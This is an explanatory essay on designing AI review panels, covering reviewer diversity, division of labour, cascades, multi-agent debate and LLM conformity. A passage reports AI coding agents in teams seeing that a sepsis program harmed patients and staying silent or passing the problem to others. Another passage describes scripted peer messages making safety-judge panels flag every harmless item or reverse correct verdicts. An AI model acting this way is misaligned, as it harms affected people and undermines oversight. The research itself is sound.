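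The same limit may apply to performance bugs, such as a database query that becomes very slow with a lot of data. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, four of the five models caught none of these bugs, and the fifth caught 4.5%. They point out that the changed lines don't show how much data the program will handle. A reviewer with that information could catch more of these bugs than any of the five models did, even if it were a copy of one of them.

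### Is a weaker but different reviewer worth adding?

Under the any-flag rule, diversity increases false alarms as well as catches. Suppose two reviewers each have catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, and their verdicts have the same correlation φ on faulty outputs as on sound ones. Compared with one reviewer alone, the pair's rates rise by:

catch rate: (1 − φ) × c × (1 − c)

false-alarm rate: (1 − φ) × f × (1 − f)

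Halving 1 − φ halves both increases. A different model of equal quality therefore adds more catches than a second run of the same model, but it adds more false alarms in the same proportion.

Adding a weaker model as a second reviewer gives a worse trade-off between errors caught and false alarms. The table shows what various second reviewers would add to a first reviewer that catches 55% of faulty outputs and flags 6% of sound ones. The figures are per 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and every second reviewer also flags 6% of sound outputs. The correlations are illustrative, but 0.4 is close to the average that Kohli measured between judges, most of them from different families.

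| Second reviewer | Catch rate | φ | Extra faulty outputs caught | Extra sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | 55% | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Different model, equally good | 55% | 0.4 | 15 | 30 |
| Different model, weaker | 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 30 |
| Weaker reviewer with independent errors | 30% | 0 | 14 | 51 |

The weaker model catches slightly fewer new errors than a second run of the first model would, and raises three times as many new false alarms. It has to be very different from the first model to catch as many new errors as a model that is as good as the first and moderately correlated with it.

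Checking each flag in a second stage makes a weaker reviewer more worth adding. If that stage confirms 90% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, the weaker model with a correlation of 0.4 adds 4 catches and 6 false alarms. The equally good model adds 13 catches and also 6 false alarms, so it is still the better choice if the panel has room for only one.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues paired models to repair Java bugs. With five fixes from each model, 17 of the 45 pairs repaired fewer bugs than their better member did alone. The worst pair repaired 15 fewer, because a weak model supplied half the fixes. When the researchers instead selected ten varied fixes for each pair, every pair repaired more bugs than its better member. The weak model CodeLlama 13B repaired only 47 bugs, but five of them were bugs that none of the other four larger models could repair.

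Using reviewers with different methods or different evidence is better supported than using different model families. In Dong's audits, mechanical checks caught many extra faults with no extra false alarms, while pooling three model families raised false alarms more than it raised catches. A mechanical check can be worth adding even if it is far weaker overall than a model. The effect of varying the instructions is harder to assess, because Dong's most successful instruction was used in every reading, so it improved the readings without making them more varied.

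A developer with a limited budget should therefore first add mechanical checks and any evidence the reviewers lack, then a strong model from outside the author's model family. A weaker model is worth trying if it catches errors the panel is known to miss, or if its flags are quick to confirm. The developer can test it on labelled outputs that the existing panel accepted, counting how many faulty ones it catches and how many sound ones it flags.

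## How should the checking be divided among reviewers?

A developer can have every reviewer check the whole output in the same way, or assign each one a different part, type of error or method. Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem, called the division of cognitive labour, in which a scientific community must decide how to divide its members among rival theories and methods.

### Why some should use the weaker method

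In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. If only model-building can reveal the structure, they will never find it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some had used the less promising method.

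Kitcher works out how many people that should be. Suppose that *n* people working on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people bring it close to that limit. There are *N* people and two methods, with limits p₁ and p₂, and Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods never both succeed. The community's chance of success is then the sum of the two methods' chances. It is highest when one more person would add equally much to either method, which happens when the number using the first method is:

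n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With ten people, limits of 60% and 30%, and *k* = 0.5, the formula assigns 5.7 people to the better method. If six people use the better method and four use the other, the community succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 60% if all ten use the better one. Some people should work on the weaker method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This is more likely when there are many people, when adding people quickly raises a method's chance of success, or when the methods are about equally promising.

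The same reasoning applies to a panel. Suppose that half of all errors are visible only to method A and the other half only to method B. Each reviewer using A catches 50% of the errors that A can reveal, and each reviewer using B catches 30% of those that B can reveal. The reviewers err independently, and the panel uses the any-flag rule. These are the catch rates for six reviewers:

| Reviewers using A | Reviewers using B | Panel's catch rate |
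|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 49% |
| 5 | 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 3 | 77% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% |
| 1 | 5 | 67% |
| 0 | 6 | 44% |

A is the better method for a reviewer working alone, since it catches 25% of all errors and B catches 15%. But if all six reviewers use A, the sixth adds only 0.8 percentage points, while the first reviewer to use B would add 15 points. Moving the sixth reviewer to B would raise the catch rate even if just 5% of errors could be caught only with B.

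The table leaves out false alarms, and so does Kitcher's model, which assumes that everyone can recognise a right answer. A panel that splits its reviewers between methods may still need a second stage to confirm each flag.

### Credit for being first

Kitcher also asks how a community could reach a good split without anyone directing it. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive. If p₁(n) is the first method's chance of success with *n* people, one of them gains by switching to the second method when:

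p₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p₁(n) / n

We can apply this rule to the six reviewers by giving credit for an error only to the first reviewer who reports it. If all six start with A, two gain by moving to B. A third would not gain, because it can expect credit for 11.7% of all errors as one of four reviewers using A, but only 11.0% as one of three using B. The panel therefore settles with four reviewers using A and two using B, and catches 72% of errors, close to the best possible 77%. If each reviewer instead got credit for every error it found, even those others also found, all six would stay with A.

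In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The rule steers people away from crowded projects, and it works best where making the same discovery twice adds little. *Novelty versus Replicability* objects that this defence assumes findings will hold up when others repeat the work. The objection also applies to reviewing. A second report of the same bug adds little if the first was certainly right, but it is useful if the first may have been a false alarm.

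Competition can also fail to split people between methods when a method achieves little until several people work on it, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory head might solve this problem by moving a whole group at once. The developer of an AI panel can assign the methods, but rewards matter more if the reviewers choose their own approach or learn one in training. In the example, giving credit only for errors that no other reviewer found would lead the six reviewers to the best split, three and three.

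### Followers and mavericks

Kitcher's scientists know how promising each method is. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who have to find out. Their landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one approach to a research topic, meaning a particular combination of questions, instruments and methods, and its height stands for the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but there are two hills. The scientists start on flat ground and follow one of three rules:

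- Controls ignore everyone else and climb when they find a slope.
- Followers move to a neighbouring square that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own.
- Mavericks move to squares that nobody has visited, and turn back when they find themselves going downhill.

| | Groups of 10 that found both peaks | Share of the hills that 400 scientists explored |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 24% after 500 rounds |
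| Followers | 0% | 17% after 1,000 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99% | 90% after 200 rounds |

Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills explored from 17% to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck. Groups made up entirely of mavericks did even better in their results. They still recommend a few mavericks among many followers, because they assume that mavericks need more resources, since a maverick can't borrow techniques and equipment from people who have already tried the same approach.

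The followers did so badly because of a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the code let followers move to a visited square if it was at least as high as their own, whereas the published rule required it to be higher. On flat ground, a follower would take one step, return to the square it had just left, and keep moving between the two.

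When Alexander and colleagues corrected the error, 100 followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% when they shared the grid with 50 mavericks. The mavericks added to the total only what they explored themselves, and did not help the followers. The controls also had a fault that made them stand still 98% of the time on flat ground. Ten agents that wandered at random until they reached a hill found both peaks in 249 steps on average, compared with 6,075 for the controls.

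Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, attributes the model's result that everyone should be a maverick to unrealistic assumptions. Thoma finds it plausible that some scientists should open up new areas while others explore those areas fully. In Thoma's alternative model, this division of labour helps, though not in every case.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish between spreading people over different approaches and mixing people who choose their approaches in different ways, as followers and mavericks do. Their criticism undermines Weisberg and Muldoon's evidence for mixing, but it doesn't affect Kitcher's argument for spreading people out, because Kitcher's prize-seekers all choose in the same way and still use different approaches. A developer can therefore divide the work among six runs of one model without first finding bold and cautious reviewers.

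Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes with many peaks, where dividing the labour helped only in particular circumstances. Scientists may have no way of recognising those circumstances. Developers who have a set of known errors are in a better position, because they can measure which errors each method catches.

### Specialists or generalists?

A developer can divide the checking by method, by type of error or by part of the output. The most direct evidence is for dividing it by method. In the experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed, a reader and a tester together missed fewer faults than two readers did.

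Dividing reviewers by type of error works only if different instructions lead them to notice different things. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of about ten thousand AI research agents that compete for computing time. Three AI judges score each research proposal: one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth the resources it needs, and one on whether it is a bold bet worth taking. On the same proposals, the first two judges' average scores were within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, while the third's was about twelve points lower. This is a reason to check whether one of the first two is redundant, although judges with similar averages can still disagree about individual proposals. Asaria and colleagues describe their judges as initial versions that still need calibrating. They also made some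 agents mavericks and others followers, and say that the best mix is still an open question.

A fair test of dividing an output into parts would compare specialists with the same number of generalists, using the same total compute. Huang and colleagues came close to this with their progressive proof checks, which nearly matched twelve full checks with a fifth of the compute. Part of that saving came from stopping at the first error.

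Suppose four reviewers each read a whole report and independently catch 30% of its errors. Together they catch 76%. If each one instead specializes in a different quarter of the report and spends the same effort there, it must catch 76% of the errors in that quarter for the panel to do as well.

That is a demanding target, but real generalists are easier to beat because they tend to miss the same errors. In Dong's study of short programs, one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the faulty programs and eight readings caught 30.0%. To beat that, eight specialists, each responsible for an eighth of the errors, would have to catch just over 30% of the errors in their own areas, about three times the share caught by one general reading.

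A panel can also combine general readings with specialist ones. Dong's eighth reading raised the catch rate by only 1.9 percentage points. Replacing it with a specialist would have raised the rate further if the specialist had caught at least three of the 110 faulty programs that the other seven readings missed. By the same logic as Kitcher's, the next reviewer should go wherever it adds the most, and after several general readings that is likely to be a specialist check.

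### Errors between the parts

Some errors lie in how the parts fit together. One module of a program may return a distance in metres while another expects feet, and each looks correct to a reviewer who reads only that module. If a fifth of the errors in the four-part report were of this kind, the specialists would have to catch 95% of the rest to match four independent generalists. Dividing the checking by type of error leaves a similar gap, because nobody looks for a type that isn't on the list.

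Specialists also give each part only one reading, so no other reviewer can correct a careless one. Jain and colleagues found that 9.7% of their models' verdicts came back in an unusable form. If four specialists each failed independently at that rate, about a third of outputs would have at least one unchecked part. A program can detect a missing verdict and request it again, but it can't easily detect a careless reading that ends in "no errors found". With four generalists, a careless reading does less damage because the other three check the same parts.

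### Responsibility for the whole

Dividing the work can also change what agents do when they notice a problem. People in a group are sometimes less likely to act in an emergency than a person alone, because each can leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of AI agents that build software, so their results apply to review panels only by analogy.

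In Srinivasan and colleagues' main experiment, AI agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. On the test data, catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to decide which to favour. Either one Claude agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it among eight coders running on the same model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times.

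With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't show that the teams were worse programmers, because a program can catch more cases by treating more patients, and programs that missed more cases tended to cost less. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between catching cases and limiting cost as the target.

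The transcripts give a better indication of what went wrong. Another Claude model read them and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it missed sepsis patients and tried to fix it. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm and said nothing, while others argued that it was acceptable or that another agent should deal with it. Across all five models, a single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This only suggests that the behaviours explain most of the difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random.

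In a second task, agents built a program that recommended news articles, and the safety score was the share of its recommendations that were not misinformation. Teams again scored lower, but the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the difference, which could be due to chance. The table shows how many percentage points higher each arrangement scored than an ordinary team across the five models.

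| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The group chat's effect varied widely. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. The safety lead was a coder whom the manager put in charge of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having a lead worked well on the sepsis task but made no clear difference on the news task. The specification, which the manager wrote and shared before dividing the work, helped modestly on both. Agents given the specification did not test the complete sepsis program more often, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each coder choose more cautiously. Using the lead and the specification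 together was the most reliable arrangement.

Reviews did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. In every version, a coder could not finish a subtask until the reviewer approved it. The gap remained even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably help either. On the sepsis task, naming one responsible agent worked better than making everyone responsible.

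A panel of specialists could copy the successful arrangement by giving one reviewer the whole output, a written statement of what the output must do, and the job of checking that the parts work together. That reviewer may also need authority, since the safety lead could repair any file itself, and a reviewer whose warnings the author can ignore might achieve less.

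## Does discussion among reviewers correct errors or spread them?

In a hypothetical panel, reviewers vote in turn, and each sees the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. Each reviewer also has a private judgement that is right 70% of the time. Faulty and sound outputs are equally common.

The first reviewer votes according to its own judgement. If the second reviewer's judgement contradicts the first vote, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume the second reviewer follows its own judgement. Now suppose the first two votes agree and the third reviewer disagrees with them. It has two judgements against one, so its best guess is to vote with the others. The fourth reviewer then can't infer the third's private judgement from its vote, so it is in the same position as the third, and so is every reviewer after it.

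Reviewers who vote in turn and can see the earlier votes may follow those votes over their own judgement. Economists call this an information cascade, after a 1992 paper by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Two early wrong votes are enough to make every later reviewer vote the same way, including those whose own judgement was correct, even though each reviewer is behaving sensibly.

The first two votes are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and split 42% of the time. After a split, the votes cancel out and the process starts again. The probability that a long sequence settles on the wrong verdict is therefore:

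0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%

By comparison, a majority of nine reviewers who vote without seeing each other's votes is wrong 9.9% of the time. With 25 such reviewers, the error rate falls below 2%. When reviewers vote in sequence and see the earlier votes, adding more reviewers never brings the error rate below 15.5%, because a cascade begins after 3.4 votes on average and later reviewers' own judgements don't affect the result.

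Deference can do even more harm under the any-flag rule. If two acceptances in a row led every later reviewer to accept, a panel of any size would catch no more errors than its first two reviewers.

Reviewers in a cascade see only votes, but in a discussion they can also give reasons that the others can check, such as "this loop never runs when the list is empty". Discussion could therefore do better than voting in turn, if the reviewers respond to the reasons and don't just follow the majority.

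### Why debate may change nothing on average

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. After a set number of rounds, they usually vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the debate itself does not make the models more likely to be right on average.

In this model, each debater has some support for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the support. After each round, it adds one unit of support to an answer for each debater who gave it, including itself. Suppose five identical debaters each start with 6 units for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five first-round answers will be right, which changes each debater's support to 9 units for the right answer and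 6 for the wrong one, still 60%. If all five are right, each debater's chance of being right in the next round rises to 73%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 40%.

More generally, take a debater with total support *A* and belief *p* in the right answer, who sees *n* answers. If the debaters it listens to also have an average belief of *p*, it can expect *np* of those answers to be right:

expected new belief = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p

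Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because it goes up and down but its expected value stays the same.

Voting does improve accuracy in this model. In the example, a majority vote on the debaters' five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. If they vote after one round of debate instead, the figure falls to 67.5%, because they have all seen the same five answers and are now more likely to give the same answer. Choi and colleagues conclude that majority voting accounts for essentially all of the improvement in accuracy.

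The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a debater's belief matches the average belief of those it listens to, as it does among identical copies that all see each other's answers. The second is that every answer carries the same weight, regardless of how good the argument for it is. Choi and colleagues relax the first assumption in an extension to mixed groups, where a measure of the group's overall belief stays constant instead.

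They also ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, covering subjects from arithmetic to medicine. These are the average accuracies when every debater saw all the answers:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

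Voting's lead with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and two rounds of debate averaged 73.4%. With Llama, voting was still 2.5 points ahead on the same six benchmarks.

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues stopped any debater that had given the right answer from changing it. This raised accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. It also preserves lucky guesses. But the result suggests that debaters often find right answers and then abandon them.

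These experiments test how panels choose answers, not how they review work for errors. If the gains come entirely from voting, they would not carry over to a panel whose reviewers each catch less than half of the errors, because a majority vote lowers that panel's catch rate. Such a panel needs a discussion in which a single reviewer who has found an error can convince those who missed it.

### Giving confident answers more weight

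One way to avoid the theorem's result is to give some answers more weight than others. Suppose that in the example above, right answers add 0.8 units of support on average and wrong ones 0.4, because the debaters are more confident when they are right. One round of debate would then raise the expected belief in the right answer from 60% to about 63.5%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that weighting answers by confidence produces this upward drift as long as confidence correlates with being right.

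Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state their confidence more accurately on a scale from 0 to 10, and to take the other debaters' confidence into account. Averaged over six benchmarks, the trained Qwen model scored 75.5% after debating, compared with 74.3% for a vote without debate and 70.3% for ordinary debate. The trained Llama model scored 70.9%, compared with 68.5% for the vote and 66.7% for ordinary debate.

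Some of this improvement may come from the extra training itself, so Zhu and colleagues trained other copies to combine answers without rewarding them for accurate confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

### Can one right reviewer persuade the rest?

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the theorem with a rival proof, also from 2025, that debate can beat voting. That proof assumes that at least one debater's first answer fits the truth better than any alternative, and that the others treat that answer as evidence. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two proofs are compatible because they describe different conditions. In practice, the benefit of debate depends on whether models can recognise a right answer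 that most of them missed.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break down the gain from debate in a way that makes this question measurable:

gain over voting = H × R + N × I − V × L

- *H* is the share of questions where at least one debater is right at first but the vote is wrong, and *R* is the fraction of these that the debate gets right.
- *N* is the share where nobody is right at first, and *I* is the fraction of these that the debate gets right.
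- *V* is the share where the first vote is right, and *L* is the fraction of these that the debate gets wrong.

Suppose the first vote is right on 70% of questions, only a minority of reviewers is right on another 12%, and no reviewer is right on the remaining 18%. If debate corrects the vote on 40% of the questions where a minority was right and 5% of those where nobody was, accuracy rises by 5.7 points. If debate also makes 4% of the right votes wrong, accuracy falls by 2.8 points, for a net gain of 2.9. Debate would lower accuracy overall if it made more than about 8% of the right votes wrong.

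Review panels can have far more room for improvement than this. In the earlier example of five independent reviewers that each catch 30% of errors, one or two reviewers find the error but are outvoted on 67% of faulty outputs. One or two also raise a false alarm on 22.5% of sound outputs. Discussion helps only if the reviewers that found real errors are more persuasive than those that raised false alarms.

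Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones. They showed a model either a correct argument or an equally long incorrect one, after removing any mention of the answer from both. In all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, the correct argument left the model leaning further towards the right answer. This violates the theorem's assumption that only the number of answers matters.

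The benefit in actual debates was modest. Across four groups of debaters and five benchmarks, the first vote was right 76.1% of the time. Having a judge decide from the first answers raised this to 76.5%, and holding three rounds of debate before the judge decided raised it to 78.5%, so the debate itself added about two percentage points. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained almost nothing from debate. On one set of mathematics problems, debates among OLMo models did worse than the first vote, even though a minority of the debaters had been right on 3% to 6% of the problems.

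Debaters can also give up right answers before they persuade anyone. In one group of four debaters, the share of questions the majority got right rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over five rounds. But the share that at least one debater got right fell from 84.0% to 76.3%, so by the end no debater held a right answer that the majority did not share. This is an example of premature consensus, in which a group agrees before it has heard or gathered the evidence that would have changed its mind. Sharing findings in stages might delay it.

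### One message that misleads the whole panel

Discussion can also move every reviewer in the wrong direction at once. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open-weight models judge whether content from six datasets was safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message with scripted lines from six named "peers", who either all gave the wrong verdict or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

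The table shows false alarms on harmless items. The last column gives the panel's expected false-alarm rate if each model had kept its own rate but erred independently of the others.

| | Average reviewer | Panel | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| After silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| After peers wrongly say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

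The majority corrected some of its members' mistakes when the peers abstained. When the peers called the items unsafe, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets.

Correlated errors are not needed to explain this. The message raised each reviewer's own error rate so far that a majority would have been wrong even if the remaining errors were independent. If six reviewers each flag 87.5% of harmless items independently, at least four of them will flag the same item 97% of the time. (The actual figure was higher because some of the models flagged almost everything.)

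Using different model families therefore doesn't protect a panel if one message can mislead most of them. The six models came from five families.

The message raised the panel's misses only from 6.3% to 7.7%. On three of the datasets, models that disagreed with their peers adopted the peers' verdict 75% of the time when it was "unsafe", but only 17% of the time when it was "safe". This caution may be specific to safety judgements. Even in those judgements, a single supposed senior authority could cause misses. When it called harmful content safe, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B reversed 76%, while two of the other models reversed none.

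The experiment is a harsh test because its peers gave no reasons and were unanimously wrong every time, whereas real reviewers would seldom all raise the same false alarm. The six models were also small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, newer models were not always more resistant. GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong verdict on 78% to 95% of the harmless items it had first judged correctly, GPT-4.1-mini on 8% to 20%, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini on 12% to 58%.

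### Repetition can look like agreement

The models' responses may not have depended on the messages coming from peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) took questions that six small models had answered correctly and asked them again after inserting six lines that asserted the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models gave up their correct answer.

| Text inserted before the second answer | Right answers abandoned |
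|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Named people in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the assertion had no apparent speaker. In a further test on two of the models, a single anonymous assertion overturned 91.6% of right answers, while six different named speakers who agreed with each other overturned 62.7%.

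If a panel works from a shared summary that states one reviewer's finding as a fact, the other reviewers may give it as much weight as a finding that several had reached independently. If they then adopt it, their agreement adds no new evidence. Assembled's two reviewers avoid this problem because only the orchestrator reads both reviews.

Hu and Qu also found that misled models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 92%. Debates that weight answers by confidence fail if confident answers are no longer more likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues' training might help, and a panel can also record each reviewer's confidence before that reviewer sees the others' verdicts.

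### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Reviewers who give in to wrong peers might still benefit from discussion if they accept correct advice just as readily. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared these two tendencies in four small models using 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six scripted peers and then answered again.

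| Peers' answers | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

Compared with mixed peers, wrong peers increased harmful changes by 47.3 percentage points, while right peers increased helpful ones by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The peers gave no explanations, which a model may need to solve a question it got wrong, and the questions that models got wrong at first were probably harder.

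The choice of baseline also exaggerates the difference. The baseline was a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was already the most common, so the baseline included some of the benefit of good advice.

The gap between harmful and helpful changes almost disappears in the study of assertions without a speaker, which used the same pool of questions. Compared with a plain request to double-check, six anonymous wrong assertions increased harmful changes by 56 points, and six right ones increased helpful changes by about the same amount. These small models seem easy to sway in either direction, so the value of discussion depends heavily on how often the other reviewers are right.

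### Blocking bad influence without blocking good influence

A developer might respond by telling reviewers to stand firm. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, again with scripted peers. It measured resistance (how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one) and receptivity (how often it gives up a wrong answer when its peers unanimously give the right one).

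| | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions from 57 academic subjects) | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8% | 94.3% |

These figures show when listening to a unanimous group pays off. Consider the questions where a model and its peers disagree and one side is right. Listening to the peers improves the model's accuracy if the share of these questions on which the peers are right is greater than:

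(1 − resistance) / (1 − resistance + receptivity)

This threshold is about 30% on MMLU, 46% on GPQA and 47% on SimpleQA. A group of peers can therefore be useful even if it loses more than half of its disagreements with the model.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity. On MMLU, all five raised resistance, though one of the increases could be chance, and each lowered receptivity by more than it raised resistance. The prompt with the strongest effect, Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3, so it is worth using only if the peers are wrong in at least two thirds of the disagreements. Hussain and Nielbo designed another prompt to avoid this trade-off by telling models to decide on the merits and to change their answer only for a reason they could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7.

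On each benchmark, the results for the five prompts and for no prompt fell close to a single line. The prompts could make a model trust its own answer more, but they did not make it better at telling good advice from bad.

Asking a model to reason through the question first helped in some subjects. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can work out the answer, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recalling facts. On GPQA, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0. Those questions can also be worked out, but the models answered only 37% of them correctly, so their own reasoning was often wrong.

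Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with smaller models. When models reasoned step by step, wrong peers overturned 37% of their right answers, down from 64%, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections. One possible reason is that a model's earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a model that had argued for a wrong answer kept relying on that argument.

Running code gives a reviewer a better independent check on another reviewer's claim than reasoning does. If one reviewer reports that a function crashes on an empty list, another can call the function with an empty list and see whether it crashes. Hussain and Nielbo expect such tools to raise both resistance and receptivity, but have not tested this. The second stages described earlier, which confirm each flag, also work by checking specific claims.

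How reviewers phrase their findings seems to matter less than what they report. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, four wrong peers overturned 22.8% of right answers on MMLU when they stated their answer plainly, 24.9% when they added a brief reason, and 18.6% when they claimed to be certain.

### Dissenters and group loyalty

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often went along with a group that was obviously wrong, but did so far less when one other person gave the right answer. Hussain and Nielbo found a weaker version of this effect in language models. One correct dissenter among the peers reduced the share of right answers overturned on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Adding a second wrong answer as a "devil's advocate" made little difference, so disagreement seems to help only when the dissenter is right. A developer can't protect a panel just by telling one reviewer to object.

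Even a correct dissenter may not help if the models are told which group each speaker belongs to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told 12 open-weight models that they and their peers belonged to groups such as AI or human, or simply "blue" or "green". The models adopted a wrong majority's answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group labels, 16.7% when the majority belonged to their own group, and 7.6% when it belonged to another.

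A correct dissenter from the same group as the majority made no clear difference. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct dissenter from the other group made the model more likely to choose the majority's answer, raising conformity to 21.4%.

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effects of group labels. Developers of review panels can also hide which model wrote each review, which is simpler.

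## Why can a less connected group of investigators reach the truth more often?

In the debates described so far, the evidence was fixed and the reviewers only had to agree on what it showed. Investigators also have to gather evidence, and what they learn depends on what they choose to test. If everyone in a group gives up on an idea, nobody collects the results that could revive it. A group whose members all see each other's results may therefore abandon a good idea too soon.

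The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the standard model of this problem in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). The model is a "bandit problem", named after a slang term for a slot machine, in which a gambler faces two machines with different odds and can learn about each one only by playing it.

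In Zollman's version, a group of agents can use an old method, which they know succeeds half the time, or a new one. They know that the new method is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one, but not which. The agents could be doctors choosing between a familiar drug and a recent one. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the new method is the better one. It uses the new method if its credence is above 0.5 and the old one if it is below.
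2. It tries the chosen method a fixed number of times and counts the successes.
3. It sees its own results and those of its neighbours in the network.
4. It updates its credence by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

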